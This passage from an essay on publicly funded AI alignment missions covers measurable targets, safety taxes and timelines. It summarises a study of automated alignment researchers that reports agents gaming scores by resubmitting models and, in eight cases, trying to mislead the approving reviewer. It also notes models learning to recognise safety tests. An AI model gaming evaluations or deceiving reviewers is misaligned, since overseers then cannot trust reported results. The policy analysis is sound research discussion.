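Missions often lead to permanent work. After a ministry licenses a tuberculosis vaccine, the health service still has to vaccinate each generation and watch for resistant strains. An alignment mission could develop tests and training methods, then hand them to a permanent agency. The ministry running the mission would have to budget for that agency from the start, or nobody would update the tests for newer models after the mission closed on its target date.

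A programme can also begin by finding out how hard alignment is. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the US government should do if it took over AGI development. She notes that Anthropic has said making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. She recommends tracking whether methods for reducing deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) keep working as models grow. If the methods stop working, the project should be ready to halt.

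This first stage could have its own end state. Researchers could publish predictions of which failures will get worse in the next generation of models, and an outside body could compare the predictions with what happens. The assessors should not depend on the programme's later budget, because that would tempt them to find the problem hard enough to need funding but not so hard that it seems hopeless.

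### What automated researchers can fix

Großmann accepts that narrow targets can be met under restricted conditions. The best recent evidence for this is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and privacy violations. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

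The scoring made it hard for a method to succeed by improving on one test alone. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. With no improvement on the third test, it would score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

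For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which is a warning against judging a mission by a single number.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so a funder could try far more ideas with them than by hiring people.

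In another experiment, a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit, so this result is weaker evidence than the hidden tests.

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight of the 39, agents tried to mislead the reviewer that approved each method. None of the methods the study reports came from this cheating, but the monitoring also relied on Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

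The study covers failures that people can already define and measure. It doesn't show that AI can solve the problem behind OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which was how to supervise work that people can't evaluate. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, they had Sonnet address all ten together when training the Opus model. A funder that ran ten separate missions could miss these side effects.

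### A safety tax that companies won't pay

A safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to make an AI system safe. Companies can easily adopt a safety training method that also makes a product more pleasant to use, but they have much less reason to adopt one that makes it slower or less capable than a rival's.

Citing Mazzucato, Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that publicly financed missions could pursue methods that companies avoid because of commercial pressure. One of their examples is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that built it would risk falling behind. A public programme with enough money would not face the same pressure.

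This is a better argument for a mission than the general importance of alignment, because it identifies work that the market is likely to neglect. But a mission can fund a safer system without being able to make anyone use it. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems will probably prefer the more accurate one, even if the other is safer. Low-carbon technology has the same problem and similar remedies. The government could buy the safer system for its own use, require it for dangerous tasks, or fund research until the difference in performance is small. Governments also compete with one another, so a public laboratory with military sponsors might be no more willing than a company to accept a slower system.

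### The criteria and the rules

The table compares "solve alignment" with the narrower goal of making models less likely to say things they have privately worked out to be false. It applies Mazzucato's five criteria, as listed in *Governing Missions*, and Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules, as given in Hill.

| Test | "Solve alignment" | Less deception |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, with wide relevance | Yes | Less inspiring, but useful to anyone who relies on AI |
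| A measurable target and a date | No agreed target, so any date is a guess | Yes, a rate on hidden tests |
| Ambitious but realistic | Unknown | Probably, judging by small models |
| Across disciplines and sectors | Yes, including law, economics and philosophy | Mostly computer science |
| Several bottom-up solutions | Yes | Yes, and they can compete on the same tests |
| The technology contains most of the cause and effect | Partly, since users, owners and other AI systems also matter | Mostly, since the change is in the model itself |
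| Uncontroversial way to judge results | No | Fairly, if the tests resemble real use |
| An existing technical core to improve | Partly, since current training may fail for AI smarter than people | Yes, current training methods |

"Solve alignment" is ambitious but doesn't set a specific target. Mazzucato (2018) wanted missions to be "concrete, measurable, and, most importantly, achievable", so by her criteria it is closer to a grand challenge than to a mission. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules support the same conclusion. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules also help to identify problems where more research is unlikely to achieve much in the short or medium term. Such research can still be worth funding, but funders have reason not to promise results by a particular date.

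### Three narrower missions

A government could draw at least three missions from the larger problem. (All the figures and dates are invented.)

| Mission | End state | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less deception | The leading models of three companies deceive 90% less often than the leading models of 2026, without losing ability | End of 2028 | A public testing institute that writes new, secret tests each year |
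| Finding hidden flaws | Programmers with AI assistance find 95% of the flaws that a rival team hides in programs of a million lines, with few false alarms | End of 2029 | A standards body that hires the rival team and pays it for every flaw the programmers miss |
| A safer public model | A model that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals performs at least 80% as well as the best commercial model on a set of research tasks | End of 2030 | Auditors from several countries, with the right to publish their findings |

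The deception mission could appear to succeed because models learn to recognise the tests. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Their scores may have risen without any improvement in their behaviour elsewhere. A company could also make its model lie less often by training it to avoid difficult questions. The institute would need to include samples from ordinary use and count unnecessary refusals as failures.

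In the second mission, the rival team can hide only the kinds of flaw it can think of. A much more capable AI system might hide something that neither team would recognise. The remaining 5% also matters, because a system that plants twenty flaws may need only one to get through. Using the most capable AI available to hide the flaws would make the test harder, but a test in 2029 could not use a system from 2035.

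The public model could meet its target and still go unused. If it performs 80% as well as the best commercial model, the commercial model is 25% better, and most customers would notice. Someone could also connect the public model to a program that acts on its answers, which would recreate much of the danger its designers had tried to remove.

The missions would be hardest to pass on paper alone if the judges could inspect models before release and see how companies trained them. A research funder can't compel a company to allow this, so the missions would need contracts or a law as well as grants.

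### When AI progress sets the date

A method for controlling very capable AI may be of little use if it arrives after the AI does, whereas a tuberculosis vaccine that arrives five years late still protects people who have not yet caught the disease. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that alignment may not be solvable in the next few years, when many experts expect very capable AI. Chen and colleagues think alignment could also improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

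Suppose dangerous systems could arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2037, with equal probability, and a funder starts work at the beginning of 2027. A project that takes two years will finish in time in all three cases. One that takes eight years will be ready in 2035, in time for only the last. If the projects cost the same and either would be enough by itself, the slow one is the better choice only if it is more than three times as likely to work. (These figures are invented too.)

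This favours quick projects, including improvements to current training methods, but a funder that backed only those would have nothing ready if AI progress was slow and the quick methods failed. It makes sense to keep some money for slower work and to review the split as forecasts change. The funder could also tie its deadlines to AI capabilities instead of dates. For example, it might require a tested way of finding hidden flaws to be ready before any company lets an AI system rewrite critical software without human review, whether that happens in 2028 or 2033.

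Delaying the dangerous systems could help more than any change to the portfolio. If every arrival date in the example were four years later, the eight-year project would be ready in two cases out of three instead of one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority to block new training runs, and checkpoints at which developers would have to show that it is safe to continue. Congress could give a board that power over an American government project, but slowing other countries' projects would require agreements with them.
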